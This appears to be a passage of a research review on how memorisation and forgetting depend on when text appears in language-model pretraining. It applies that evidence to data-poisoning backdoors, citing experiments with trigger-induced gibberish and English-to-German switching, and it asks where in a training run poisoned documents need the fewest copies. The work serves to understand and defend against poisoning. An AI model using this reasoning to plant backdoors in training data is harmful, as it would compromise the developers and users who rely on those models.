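Experiments from 2022 and 2024 showed that language models forget individual texts, quickly at first and then more slowly. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) trained a 110-million-parameter language model on a single batch of 4,096 random token sequences, some repeated up to 100 times, then resumed training on ordinary web text. They measured exposure, which rises as the model ranks the true sequence higher among possible alternatives.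 Exposure rose to about 2 and returned to the chance level of 1 within 10,000 steps. In a speech-recognition model that had trained repeatedly on its inserted sequences, exposure fell from 14.0 to 5.6 in the first 10,000 steps without them and took another 40,000 steps to reach roughly 2.

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) found that models forget facts according to a power law in the number of training steps, and that training with larger batches makes them more robust to forgetting.

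Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, needed no inserted text. They measured how much better a model predicted a training batch than just before it saw that batch, and subtracted the improvement over the same period on text it never trained on:

τ(g, c) = [Y_c(g) − Y_{g−1}(g)] − [Y_c(∞) − Y_{g−1}(∞)]

Y is the average log-likelihood of a text (higher means better predicted), g is the step at which the model saw the batch, c is the checkpoint, and ∞ marks the unseen text. If the log-likelihood of the batch rises by 5 and that of the unseen text rises by 3, the model's memorisation of the batch is the difference, 2. At c = g this difference measures acquisition, and at the last checkpoint it combines acquisition and retention.

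Lesci and colleagues measured memorisation in Pythia models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters, using about 100 sequences from every 1,000 training steps. Initial memorisation was strongest early in training and declined along with the cosine learning rate. Memorisation of a sequence then faded, levelling off about 25,000 steps after the model saw it. Larger models retained more, and the smallest retained nothing measurable. At the last checkpoint in their main analysis, the models had memorised the most recent batches best and showed no statistically clear memorisation of many earlier ones.

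That checkpoint was step 95,000 of 143,000, the end of the first pass through the data. If the learning rate followed a cosine curve down to a tenth of its peak, it would still have been about a third of the peak at that step, so recent text had an advantage well before the final small steps. Lesci and colleagues suggest that the schedule explains this advantage, because large early steps overwrite more of what came before, but they could not test this because they had only one schedule.

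When Lesci and colleagues counted correctly predicted tokens instead of using log-likelihood, they no longer detected most of the immediate memorisation in the 410-million-parameter model. Pythia's developers had earlier found that position in the training order had no effect, which Lesci and colleagues attributed to differences in metrics and statistics. An attack success rate also counts visible successes, so it could miss a weak backdoor in the same way.

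Of these older experiments, only one by Jagielski and colleagues comes close to separating recency from the learning rate, and it used an image classifier. They cut the learning rate tenfold at the sixtieth pass through the data and inserted examples shortly before and after the cut. The two groups were almost equally recent, but the model forgot the earlier group significantly more slowly. The earlier examples had produced full-sized updates, and the updates that followed were a tenth as large. This agrees with the code-placement tests, in which the best position was also just before a sudden drop in the learning rate.

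### Text inserted at known points since 2025

Newer experiments insert text into much larger runs. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained six models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions, some up to 256 times, within only one half or quarter of each run. By the end of training, the model trained on this text in the first quarter had not memorised it, while the model trained on it in the last quarter had memorised more than a model whose insertions were spread over the whole run.

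This is the clearest demonstration that more of a text can remain in the final model when it appears late in training, but it measures only the combined result of how much the model learned and how much it then kept. The six runs shared a training recipe, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of recency from that of the learning rate. Packing the copies into a quarter of the run also put them closer together, which could have contributed to the difference.

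Wei and colleagues also found that 8-billion-parameter models memorised text repeated the same number of times less well in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. Recitation therefore depends on the text's share of the data. Souly and colleagues argue that backdoors depend instead on the number of poisoned documents, so recitation and backdoors may follow different rules.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, KTH Royal Institute of Technology, 2026) reports the most informative experiment so far. The team repeated the official mid-training of OLMo 2 1B, a fully open model with 1 billion parameters. This stage covers 50 billion tokens in 23,852 updates, while the learning rate falls linearly to zero. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, inserted one at random from each pair, and kept everything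 else in the official order. For comparison, they used the developers' own model, trained with the same random seed but on none of these documents.

The main analysis covers 4,832 pairs of documents in which the model saw one document once and never saw the other. At the end of mid-training, seeing a document once had raised its log-likelihood by an average of 0.0221 per token relative to its partner, which makes each token about 2% more probable.

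Judged by the final model alone, position had only a modest effect. Over the first 90% of the stage, the gain rose by 0.00036 for every 1,000 updates by which a document came later. It would be easy to conclude that the model forgets nothing. The intermediate checkpoints show otherwise:

| When the model read the document | Gain at the first checkpoint afterwards | Share left at the end | Gain left at the end (the product) |
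|---|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% | 0.018 |
| After update 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% | 0.018 |

Early documents had almost four times as much effect as late ones when the model read them, but the model then lost almost four-fifths of that effect, so the lasting gain was nearly the same for both. Because the lasting gain had risen slowly with position before the last part of the stage, this suggests that it fell again there, which fits the re-evaluation curves under linear decay.

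Across all positions, 68% of the initial gain remained after 1,000 to 2,000 updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000 and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. Weight decay alone would erase the gain far more slowly. At a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁴ and a weight decay of 0.1, it shrinks an update's contribution to the parameters by only about 4% in 1,500 steps. Most of the forgetting must therefore come from how later updates change the model, which the drift term in the previous section was meant to capture.

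The first measurement came an average of 495 updates after the model read the text, so the true initial gains were higher and the share that survived was lower. This delay probably hides more of the gain for text read earlier, because the updates that followed were larger. That may help explain why the measured gain fell only fourfold from the earlier group to the later one, while the learning rate fell roughly tenfold.

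Banaei and colleagues separate acquisition from retention, but they don't fully separate recency from the learning rate, because both change with position in a single schedule. They warn that the cancellation would not hold under a schedule that decays differently. They also inserted nothing in the last 1% of the stage, and they cannot use this experiment to compare mid-training with the 4 trillion tokens of pretraining before it.

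If a backdoor behaved like these documents, N(p) would be nearly flat across such a stage. But a backdoor has to work in new prompts, and a model's memory of a document carries over only partly even to another version of the same document. After the model read the LaTeX source of a scientific paper, its gain on text extracted from the PDF was about a third of its gain on the LaTeX (0.35, with a wide margin of error).

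The model also learned what the inserted documents had in common. Scientific papers that neither model had read became 0.042 per token more likely in the model with the insertions, which included many other papers. A paper gained less, 0.023, from being inserted itself. A model trained on several hundred poisoned documents also learns what they share, but Banaei and colleagues do not report how this effect depends on position.

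### Repeated text

Planting several poisoned documents for one backdoor is a kind of repetition, so the effect of extra copies also matters. Banaei and colleagues inserted some scientific papers several times. The last column of the table gives the share of those papers that a test of the final model could identify as training data, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of papers not in its training data.

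| Copies | Gain per token | Papers identified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.040 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.080 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.159 | 79% |

The gain grew almost in proportion to the number of copies and had not levelled off by 32. Between two and four copies, the share identified rose much more steeply than the gain, because a document counts as identified only if it crosses a threshold. These percentages are rough, since each level had only about 100 pairs. A threshold of this kind may also make an attack success rate change abruptly.

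Duplicating examples also affects how models forget them, but the findings seem to conflict. Jagielski and colleagues found that models took longer to forget repeated examples, while Chang and colleagues found that models trained on duplicated data forgot faster. Both can be true if repetition makes a model memorize an example more strongly at first but also lose that memory faster.

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) gives a possible reason for the faster loss. In the Pythia models, the gradients of duplicated sequences were misaligned with other influences in training, so ordinary text pushed the models away from those sequences, and the models needed more copies to memorise them. Rare sequences were not affected in the same way. In Wang and colleagues' formula, an earlier document loses influence through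 a different process, in which later text makes it redundant by teaching the same thing. Clean text cannot make a backdoor redundant, but it may still push the model away from it, and how strongly it does so has to be measured on backdoors.

### Traces of training order inside the model

Models can also retain information about when they learned something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six datasets in succession. Each dataset contained questions and answers about different famous people, with their names replaced by random strings. They then asked the model about these names and recorded its activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. The average activations for the six datasets lay along a line in the order of training. A linear classifier distinguished names in the first dataset from names in the last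 with about 90% accuracy, including names left out of the classifier's own training.

The learning rate stayed at 5×10⁻⁵ throughout, so learning rate decay cannot explain the result. Of these studies, this one most cleanly separates the effect of data order from that of learning rate, but it does not measure how strong a behaviour is or how long it lasts.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues first tested whether the line reflects only how recently the model had seen each dataset. Training the model again on an earlier dataset moved that dataset's average to the "most recent" end. But tripling the training on a dataset also moved its average further in that direction. After 30 more passes over all six datasets mixed together, the model had seen them all equally recently, yet the classifier was still about 63% accurate, against 50% for guessing. They conclude that recency is only part of what the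 activations encode and leave the exact interpretation open.

Differences in activation size or model confidence did not explain the signal either. After extra training, the model itself could identify which of two stages was correct for about 80% of new names. It is unknown whether models ever use this information without such training, or whether it forms during pretraining from scratch.

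## Curated data at the end of pretraining: what developers gained

Many developers believe that text influences a model most when it comes last. This belief comes more from practice than from studies of forgetting. Developers saved their best text for the end of pretraining, and benchmark scores rose. In 2024, MiniCPM's developers published the first detailed account of pretraining in two phases, the second of which combined a fast learning-rate decay with high-quality text and instruction data. The developers of Nemotron, JetMoE and OLMo 1.7 soon reported gains from annealing as well. According to *Zamba* (2024), a report on a 7-billion-parameter model, other teams may have used the same approach before MiniCPM without disclosing it.

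If curated data is more effective because it comes at the end of pretraining, poisoned data might be more effective there too. But in most published runs, developers changed several other things when they introduced the curated data, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from its position.

### Scores before and after the last stage

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* gives benchmark scores for four models at the end of general pretraining and after mid-training. Each model's average score covers ten benchmarks, including GSM8K (school maths word problems) and MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in many subjects).

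| Model | Average, before and after | GSM8K, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 31.9 → 43.7 | 3.3 → 43.8 | 26.9 → 44.3 |
| 7B | 53.0 → 62.9 | 24.1 → 67.5 | 59.8 → 63.7 |
| 13B | 58.9 → 68.3 | 37.3 → 75.1 | 63.4 → 67.5 |
| 32B | 66.3 → 73.3 | 56.2 → 78.8 | 72.9 → 74.9 |

These gains are large for a stage that takes 5% to 10% of the training compute, but they are very uneven. The 7B model gained 43 points on GSM8K and 2.5 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. The developers had noticed that their models were poor at maths after pretraining, so they chose late data partly by its effect on 200 GSM8K problems and included GSM8K's training problems in the mixture. Mathematical web pages and proof code made up about 0.6% of the general pretraining data, whereas the developers could draw on 10.7 billion tokens of maths for the 7B model's late runs, each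 50 billion tokens long.

The learning rate also changed. The 7B model finished general pretraining four-fifths of the way through its cosine schedule, with the rate a little under a fifth of its peak, and the rate then fell to zero. This decay lowers the loss even when the data stay the same, so some of the improvement would have come without any curated text. The table also has no run trained on the same maths data earlier in pretraining for comparison.

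One experiment held the late data fixed. The developers pretrained two models on 2 trillion tokens, one with twice the peak learning rate of the other, and then decayed both learning rates to zero over 100 billion high-quality tokens. The models' average scores on general benchmarks differed by 0.1 points, but the model with the higher rate scored 2.8 points higher on GSM8K. It may have learned more maths because it took larger steps on the late maths data, although its rate had also been higher throughout pretraining. The developers want more study before anyone relies on the result.

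OLMo 2's developers also ran the last stage several times from the same checkpoint and averaged the resulting parameters. For the 7B model, they made three runs over the same 50 billion tokens, each in a different random order, so a document in that sample appears at a different position in each run. For the 13B model, they made three runs of 100 billion tokens and a fourth of 300 billion. If a document appears only in the fourth, averaging cuts its direct contribution to the final parameters to a quarter.

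### Llama 3: a gain at 8 billion parameters and none at 405 billion

The developers of Llama 3 report the best-known evidence on both sides in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). They tried annealing on the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of competition problems. For a pretrained 8-billion-parameter model, this improved the validation scores by 24.0% and 6.4%. For the 405-billion-parameter model the improvement was negligible. (The released models did not get this data, because Meta kept the training sets of common benchmarks out of the annealing mixture.)

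Meta's explanation is that the larger model already reasons well from examples in its prompt and doesn't need training problems of the same kind. That is plausible for GSM8K, where the 405B model scores 96.8% after post-training and has little left to gain. It's less convincing for MATH, where the same model scores 73.8% and has much more room to improve.

*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* offers another explanation, based on update weights. The 405B model's learning rate fell from a peak of 8×10⁻⁵ to 8×10⁻⁷ during the main pretraining schedule, then to zero over the 40 million tokens of final annealing. With batches of 16 million tokens, that annealing lasted about three steps. Even if all three had used the full 8×10⁻⁷, their summed learning rate would be 3% of a single step at the peak, so the data in those batches could hardly have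 affected the model.

Meta doesn't specify whether the maths test on the 405B model used this 40-million-token phase. When Meta used annealing to judge new datasets, it took a half-trained 8B model and decayed its learning rate to zero over 40 billion tokens, a thousand times as many, with 30% of the weight on the new dataset. If the 405B test was similarly long, the model had far more opportunity to learn from the maths, and Meta's own explanation looks better. I would therefore not use the 405B result as evidence that late data fails in large models. The 8B result also doesn't show that late data is especially effective, because Meta reports no run in which the 8B model was trained on the same problems earlier.

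The arithmetic about the released model's last three steps holds in any case, and other runs are even more extreme. In the OLMo 2 1B mid-training that Banaei and colleagues repeated, the learning rate reaches zero slightly early and stays there for the last 11 of 23,852 updates. Those updates process about 23 million tokens without changing the model's weights, so a poisoned document among them would have no effect, even at the very end of pretraining.

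### How early the curated phase should begin

In *Maximize Your Data's Potential* (2024), a study of two-phase pretraining, Steven Feng and colleagues tested several points at which to switch to a high-quality data blend. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness report that the best result came from using that blend for the final 40% of training. If the final steps counted most, one would expect a short phase at the very end to work best.

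OLMo 2 13B was trained on its curated blend for only the final 5.7% of its tokens. That figure applies to the longest of its four late runs, which used 300 billion tokens after the first 5 trillion; for the other three it would be about 2%. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness computed a predicted re-evaluation curve for each recipe. For Feng's schedule, the predicted dip is broad and lines up with the final 40%. For OLMo 2's, it is much narrower and lines up with the final 5.7%. The match for Feng's schedule is more informative because Feng and colleagues had compared several starting points. OLMo 2's developers picked one late phase for the full-size model, and nobody knows whether a longer one would have done better.

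Even Feng's comparison varies quantity along with position. A blend that fills the last 40% of a run supplies more curated tokens, or more repetitions of them, than the same blend in the last 10%. The best starting point therefore depends on how much the model gains from more curated text and loses from less variety, as well as on when it retains text best. Bergsma and colleagues held the quantity fixed in one test. They inserted their 1.3-billion-token block of maths-rich text about 97% of the way through the 3.9-billion-parameter model's pretraining, where they predicted the low point of the curve. This matched their best result from continued pretraining.

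### Comparisons at a fixed position

Some developers have separated the effect of the curated text from that of the learning rate decay. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes short test runs of 5 to 10 billion tokens, called microanneals, each of which includes a candidate dataset. The developers compare each microanneal with a run at the same stage of training on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. Since the web-only model also gets the extra training, a difference in scores is evidence of the dataset's effect. They then test promising datasets in mixtures of 100 billion tokens to see whether they still help in combination. Because every candidate is added at the end of pretraining, the method can rank datasets but can't show whether the end was the right place for them.

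*Index SLM Technical Report*, from the video platform Bilibili, describes a similar test of instruction data. Two runs started from the same checkpoint at the end of the constant-rate phase, and each trained for 50,000 steps of decay. The only difference was that one mixture contained 7% instruction data, which at the batch size of 4 million tokens would be about 14 billion tokens. The model trained on that mixture scored 51.2 on MMLU against 43.8 for the other, and 28.9 against 12.8 on GSM8K, but it did worse on HellaSwag, at 57.8 against 63.2. These results show that a modest share of late text can change a model's behaviour a great deal, particularly when the text resembles the test. The report does not test whether the same instruction data would have had less effect in the middle of the run.

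The same report's four-way comparison comes closer to testing how data and learning rate interact. Late curated text raised the score under a warmup-stable-decay schedule but slightly lowered it under a cosine schedule. The best of the four runs averaged 38.10 on six multiple-choice benchmarks. In a separate test with a 100-million-parameter model, the schedule alone made almost no difference to the final loss or scores, so the gain seems to need both the curated text and a learning rate high enough for the model to learn from it.

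The developers suspect that a model needs time to adapt after the data change, and that the learning rate at the end of the cosine schedule is too low for that. But guessing would score about 25 on these benchmarks, so a model that scores 38.10 is weak, and the drop under cosine was small. The same team's 1.9-billion-parameter model also rose from about 26 to 33 on MMLU and from 27 to 36 on a similar Chinese exam between 1 trillion and 1.2 trillion tokens, although the data mixture and learning rate stayed the same. The team can't explain this jump, which would have looked like an effect of curated data if they had switched to it at 1 trillion tokens.

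### The case that decay wastes the best data

Luo and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, turned the usual practice around, arguing that a developer who saves the best text for the end of a decay gives it the least weight. Their main experiment with text sorted from worst to best measured loss on high-quality held-out text. Their benchmark averages are less tidy:

| Order of the data | Learning rate | Final model | Average score |
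|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Cosine | Last checkpoint | 49.13 |
| Sorted | Cosine | Last checkpoint | 49.73 |
| Random | Warmup-stable-decay | Last checkpoint | 50.56 |
| Sorted | Warmup-stable-decay | Last checkpoint | 50.34 |
| Random | Constant | Average of six checkpoints | 49.94 |
| Sorted | Constant | Average of six checkpoints | 50.95 |

Sorting raised the average benchmark score by a full point with a constant learning rate and lowered it by 0.2 under warmup-stable-decay, in line with the loss results. Under a cosine schedule, sorting raised the score by 0.6, even though the damage to the loss was greatest there. Differences this small on eight benchmarks are suggestive at best.

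Luo and colleagues also imitated mid-training, with 29 billion tokens of ordinary web text followed by 5 billion of filtered text. The standard recipe, with random order inside each phase and a learning rate that decays during the second, scored 47.49. Keeping the rate constant and averaging checkpoints instead raised this only to 47.71, even though the model now trained on the filtered text at the full rate. Sorting the filtered phase as well didn't help (47.45). The score rose to 48.69 only when they sorted both phases. Most of the gain here therefore came from the order of the earlier, poorer text, which counts against the simple explanation that decay wastes the curated data at the end. They suggest that sorting the poorer phase moves any harmful text that cleaning missed to the beginning, which gives the model time to forget it. They didn't test this claim about retention, but experiments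 with poisoned data could.

To show why decay can hurt, they analyse a model with two parameters. One parameter has to travel a distance L to reach its best value, and the M training examples, sorted by quality, mark out the way there. The other only picks up noise. When the learning rate decays over the last 10% of the steps, the steps become too small to follow the best examples, and the model stops short. Its expected loss stays proportional to L², however many examples there are. With a constant rate and an average over roughly the last M^(2/3) steps, the loss instead shrinks as

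expected loss ≲ M^(−2/3) L²

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. For a million examples, that is a ten-thousandth of L². A much shorter decay achieves the same rate, because it leaves the model less distance to cover in small steps.

In the language-model experiments, the best compromise was to let the learning rate fall to about a third of its peak and also average checkpoints. With sorted data, this raised the average score by a little over 1.6 points compared with the standard recipe.

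Some developers have tried keeping the learning rate high until the end of pretraining. *PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B Technical Report* (2025) describes experiments with a final rate of 10⁻³, against 10⁻⁵ in the baseline. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) give another reason to keep the rate high, which is that models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters did better after fine-tuning when pretraining had no decay. If such recipes spread, models will become more sensitive to the data at the end of a run. The last batches would move the parameters a hundred times as far at 10⁻³ as at 10⁻⁵. If the developer then took an equal average of six checkpoints, as in *Puro-2B*, a document used just before the last checkpoint would keep a sixth of its update, which is still about 17 times as much as with decay to 10⁻⁵.

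### What the theory predicts

Two theoretical papers from 2026 take up the conflict and ask which combination of data order and schedule would be best. From their simplified model, in which better data are only less noisy, Zhu and colleagues derive a scaling law:

excess loss ≍ t⁻ˢ + η ∫₀ᵗ K(t − u) σ²(u) / b(u) du, with K(v) = (v + 1)^−(2 − 1/β)

The sign ≍ means "equal up to a constant factor". The first term is what the model has yet to learn after training for time t, and it shrinks more slowly when the task is hard (small s). The second term adds up the noise from every earlier moment u. It grows with the noise in the data (σ²) and shrinks with batch size (b), and K measures how much of the noise from moment u remains. β describes how quickly the problem's features fall off in importance. With β = 2, noise from 100 time units before the end counts about a thousandth as much as noise from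 the last moment.

Clean data should therefore go where K(T − t)/b(t)² is largest, with T the end of training and b(t) the batch size at time t. The batch size is squared because a larger batch both averages out more of its own noise and uses more of the scarce clean text. At a constant batch size, the best place is the end. But if noise is the main obstacle, the optimal schedule for increasing the batch size keeps this ratio constant throughout training. Under that schedule it makes no difference where the clean data go, so late placement helps only if the developer's schedule is suboptimal.

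The theory fixes the learning rate and varies the batch size, but reducing the batch size has a similar effect to raising the rate because the model takes more steps over the same text. Zhu and colleagues therefore cut the batch size when the curated text arrives, hold it there and raise it again at the end. They tested this on a 15-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, during 108 billion tokens of mid-training. The average score was 1.70 points higher than with warmup-stable-decay and 2.98 points higher than with cosine. This supports their advice about how to train on late curated text, but the test covered only the schedule within mid-training, so it does not compare late text with early text.

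*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* addresses that comparison directly. Here curated text trains some features that web text doesn't touch. Let γ(t) be the curated share of the batch at time t, and let

R(s) = ∫ₛᵀ η(t) γ(t) dt

R(s) is the summed learning rate of all the curated text still to come after time s. The expected final loss on curated text is then

A + ½ Σᵢ λᵢ θᵢ(0)² e^(−2λᵢR(0)) + ½h Σᵢ λᵢ νᵢ ∫₀ᵀ η(s)² e^(−2λᵢR(s)) ds

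A comes from features that both kinds of text train equally, and the order of the data does not affect it. The middle term is the part of feature i's starting error, θᵢ(0), that the model hasn't yet corrected. The last term is noise that later curated updates haven't removed. λᵢ is how strongly curated text trains the feature, νᵢ is its noise, and h is the time between steps.

Suppose curated text makes up 10% of this stage. At a constant learning rate, R(0) is 0.1ηT wherever the developer puts it, so the middle term doesn't change. Putting it all at the end is then best, because more curated training follows each moment when noise can enter. If the rate instead falls linearly to zero, R(0) is 0.005ηT with all the curated text at the end and 0.05ηT with it spread evenly. If the decay is strong enough, putting all the curated text at the end is no longer best. With some further assumptions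 and a long enough run, the best plan begins with web text alone, then mixes in a growing share of curated text as the rate falls, and ends with curated text alone.

The reversal that the formula implies appeared in experiments with 25% and 47.75% maths, as well as the 10% already described, and in a mixture-of-experts model with 2.99 billion parameters. The researchers had already found in all 19 sweeps that the decay is best started after the curated text has entered, and a second theorem, for small curated budgets, explains this result. The best decay length also stayed the same in the mixture-of-experts model when they used code instead of maths.

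The theory largely omits forgetting, which matters when applying it to poison. It assumes that web text only adds noise to the curated features, so a lesson learned early doesn't fade in the usual sense. If a backdoor had features entirely of its own, the effect of its documents would then depend roughly on their summed learning rate, and the end of learning-rate decay would be a poor place for them. But Banaei and colleagues measured substantial forgetting in a real run, which would favor later placement.

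### Position by itself

Most of the evidence from developers compares a model trained on better text late in pretraining with a model not trained on that text at all, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the timing. The share of curated text also usually rises in the late phase, often steeply, and so does repetition. For example, OLMo 2's copy of the GSM8K training problems is under 3 million tokens long, so giving it even 1% of a 40-billion-token annealing run would mean about 150 passes over the same problems.

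An attacker with a fixed number of documents does not automatically get either benefit. If 250 poisoned documents land in one of the 7B model's 50-billion-token late runs, they are 78 times as dense as they would be if spread across its 3.9 trillion tokens of general pretraining, but the model still trains on only 250 of them. If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their density, as Souly and colleagues argue, the extra density helps the attacker little.

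The placement tests by Bergsma and colleagues and the joint-schedule experiments are better evidence, because they varied where a fixed amount of text appeared within a run. They show that position matters for ordinary curated text, and that the learning rate can change which position is best. This is evidence against a general rule that the poison count N(p) an attacker needs falls towards the end of training. A run that keeps its learning rate high until shortly before the finish could well be more vulnerable late on, while a long decay to zero could protect the final batches. Measuring the size of any such effect for a backdoor would require runs that vary the position of the poison itself.

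## The same poison at different points of pretraining

Souly and colleagues came closest to directly testing whether it matters when in pretraining a model sees poisoned data. They resumed one model's pretraining from three different points and gave it the same kind of poisoned batches each time. They also trained 72 models from scratch with poison spread evenly over the whole run, which provides a baseline for how many poisoned documents a backdoor needs.

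### The baseline: poison scattered over the whole run

The 72 models have 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Models of every size were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which the Chinchilla scaling study found to be the best use of a fixed compute budget. The two smaller sizes were also trained on half and on twice that amount. Souly and colleagues put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data, and ran each of the 24 combinations of model size, amount of data and number of poisoned documents with three random seeds.

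The poisoned documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured how much perplexity rose after the trigger on 300 held-out texts, where an increase of 50 means the text is visibly degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the average increase at the end of training was more than 200 for every model size, but the attack failed at every size with 100.

The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. This twentyfold dilution did not weaken the attack. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, published a summary with curves in which the smallest model ended with the weakest backdoor.

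The same curves show when the backdoor appeared. The 7B and 13B models hardly reacted to the trigger until they had trained on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents. The effect then climbed steeply and reached full strength by 200 to 300. In the 2B model, the effect jumped somewhere between 100 and 200 documents, and in the 600M model, somewhere between 150 and 250.

These counts offer an indirect test of whether the poison's position matters. In the runs with 500 poisoned documents, the backdoor emerged about a quarter of the way through training, after the models had seen roughly 125 of them. In the runs with 250, it emerged in the two largest models 55% to 60% of the way through, after roughly 140 to 150. Those documents came later and were half as dense. If the learning rate followed a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak, it would also have dropped from about 87% of the peak to about 45%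 between the two points. Together, these differences raised the number of documents needed by perhaps a fifth at most, and variation between seeds could account for that.

The runs measure some retention as well as acquisition, because the effect of the first poisoned documents must last until the hundredth arrives. For the 13B model with 250 poisoned documents, about a billion tokens of clean text separated each one from the next. The backdoor could hardly have built up if clean text quickly erased the effect of each document. Larger models may forget less, but the 600M models allow a comparison at one size. Increasing their training data from half to twice the standard amount widened the average gap between poisoned documents from 24 million to 96 million tokens, and the backdoor still emerged after about the same number of them.

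This design can't isolate what the last poisoned documents contribute, because the backdoor usually worked before they arrived and extra poison had no visible effect. The models with 500 documents finished with perplexity increases of about 355 to 460, no higher than those of the 7B and 13B models with 250. A timing test with 100 documents might have been more sensitive, since that dose failed but lies just below the point where the larger models began to react. Souly and colleagues did not train models with all 100 documents early or all 100 late.

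### Three checkpoints of one model

For the direct test, they used Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published its intermediate checkpoints along with the optimiser's state. With both, a researcher can resume the original training almost as if it had never stopped. This time the backdoor made the model switch from English to German.

Pythia's full run has 143,000 steps, each on a batch of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. Souly and colleagues resumed training from its checkpoints at steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000, and trained each one on ten batches in which every sequence was poisoned.

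| Checkpoint | Clean tokens already seen | Original learning rate, as a share of the peak | Steps left in the run | Share of the run's summed learning rate still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | 73 billion | 87% | 108,000 | 57% |
| 71,000 | 149 billion | 55% | 72,000 | 24% |
| 142,000 | 298 billion | 10% | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The values in the learning-rate columns are estimates. They ignore warmup and assume a cosine schedule that ends at a tenth of the peak learning rate, which *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) describes as the usual endpoint.

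In the first version of the experiment, all three copies trained at the learning rate from step 142,000, the lowest of the three, so they differed mainly in how much clean text they had already seen. Each copy reached a high ASR after an average of four poisoned batches over three seeds. A fourfold increase in earlier clean training did not change how easily the model could be poisoned.

In the second version, each copy trained at its original learning rate, so the earliest copy took steps almost nine times as large as the latest copy's. It still needed roughly the same number of poisoned batches. The main difference was that its results were noisier.

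### Why the larger steps did not help

The second result is surprising, because the update weights would lead one to expect the opposite. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to their Pythia results:

ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^β)

The paper describes β as the number of poisoned samples, but the formula matches the checkpoint experiment only if β counts fully poisoned batches. With β counted in batches, the formula gives an ASR of 14% after one batch, 48% after two, 76% after three and 90% after four. It has no term for the amount of clean data. The paper notes that other formulas could fit about as well, so this one is best read as a description of the curve.

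Souly and colleagues' results show that the model did not acquire this backdoor in proportion to the learning rate between steps 35,000 and 142,000. If it had, one batch at step 35,000 would have had as much effect as almost nine batches at step 142,000, and by the formula the ASR would have jumped above 99% immediately. They saw nothing like this.

One possible reason is that learning the backdoor takes several steps in sequence. Each batch's gradient is computed after the previous update, so a series of small steps can correct itself in a way that one very large step can't. The large step may even overshoot, which would fit the noisier results at the early checkpoint.

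The measurements are also coarse. Each poisoned batch adds 1,024 sequences, so the experiment can't detect a difference of a few hundred in the number of poisoned documents an attack needs. An ASR close to 100% can also hide differences in a backdoor's strength. Lesci and colleagues used a finer measure, small changes in likelihood, and found that Pythia models' immediate memorisation of ordinary text declined with the learning rate. A backdoor planted late in training could be weaker by that measure and still switch the language nearly every time.

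The result also covers only part of the range of learning rates that matters for annealing, because Pythia's rate never falls below 10% of its peak. According to the schedules that Mo and colleagues list, OLMo 2 13B's rate fell from 9×10⁻⁴ to 9×10⁻⁵ along a cosine curve, then linearly to zero during annealing. The rate was therefore already at 10% of its peak when annealing began, and it fell to 5% by the halfway point and below 1% in the last tenth. Zamba's annealing covers an even wider range, from 1.1×10⁻⁴ down to 1×10⁻⁷.

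The required number of documents must rise somewhere in that range, because a model trained at a learning rate of zero learns nothing. The checkpoint experiment doesn't show where the rise begins, but in the same paper's fine-tuning experiments, lower learning rates required more poisoned examples.

### What clean training removed

Souly and colleagues also tested retention at the latest checkpoint. They trained it on five poisoned batches and then on clean text for the roughly 1,000 steps left in the run. The attack success rate fell approximately with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so it dropped about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. At the end of the run, the backdoor still worked some of the time. The model's scores on seven standard benchmarks were within one percentage point of the clean model's.

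A logarithmic decline would make backdoors very durable. If the same curve held for a model poisoned at step 71,000, all 72,000 remaining steps would lower its ASR by only 1.6 times as much as the first 1,000 of them. But the slow decline appeared at the lowest learning rate of the run, where clean text also changes the model least. By the estimates in the table, the learning rates over 1,000 steps at that point add up to the same total as about 115 steps at the earliest checkpoint's original rate. Clean training could well remove a backdoor much faster in the middle of the run.

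Some evidence comes from the middle of pretraining. Starting from step 71,000, Souly and colleagues trained the model on several mixtures of clean and poisoned batches until the attack success rate (ASR) was close to 100%, then on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The ASR declined slowly in all three cases they followed, but along different paths. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. With only three cases, they don't claim a rule for which mixtures produce lasting backdoors.

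These cases weaken the comparison between checkpoints. All three backdoors worked almost perfectly at the start, and their initial ASR did not predict how long they would last. The equally high ASR at steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 therefore doesn't mean the backdoors were equally durable.

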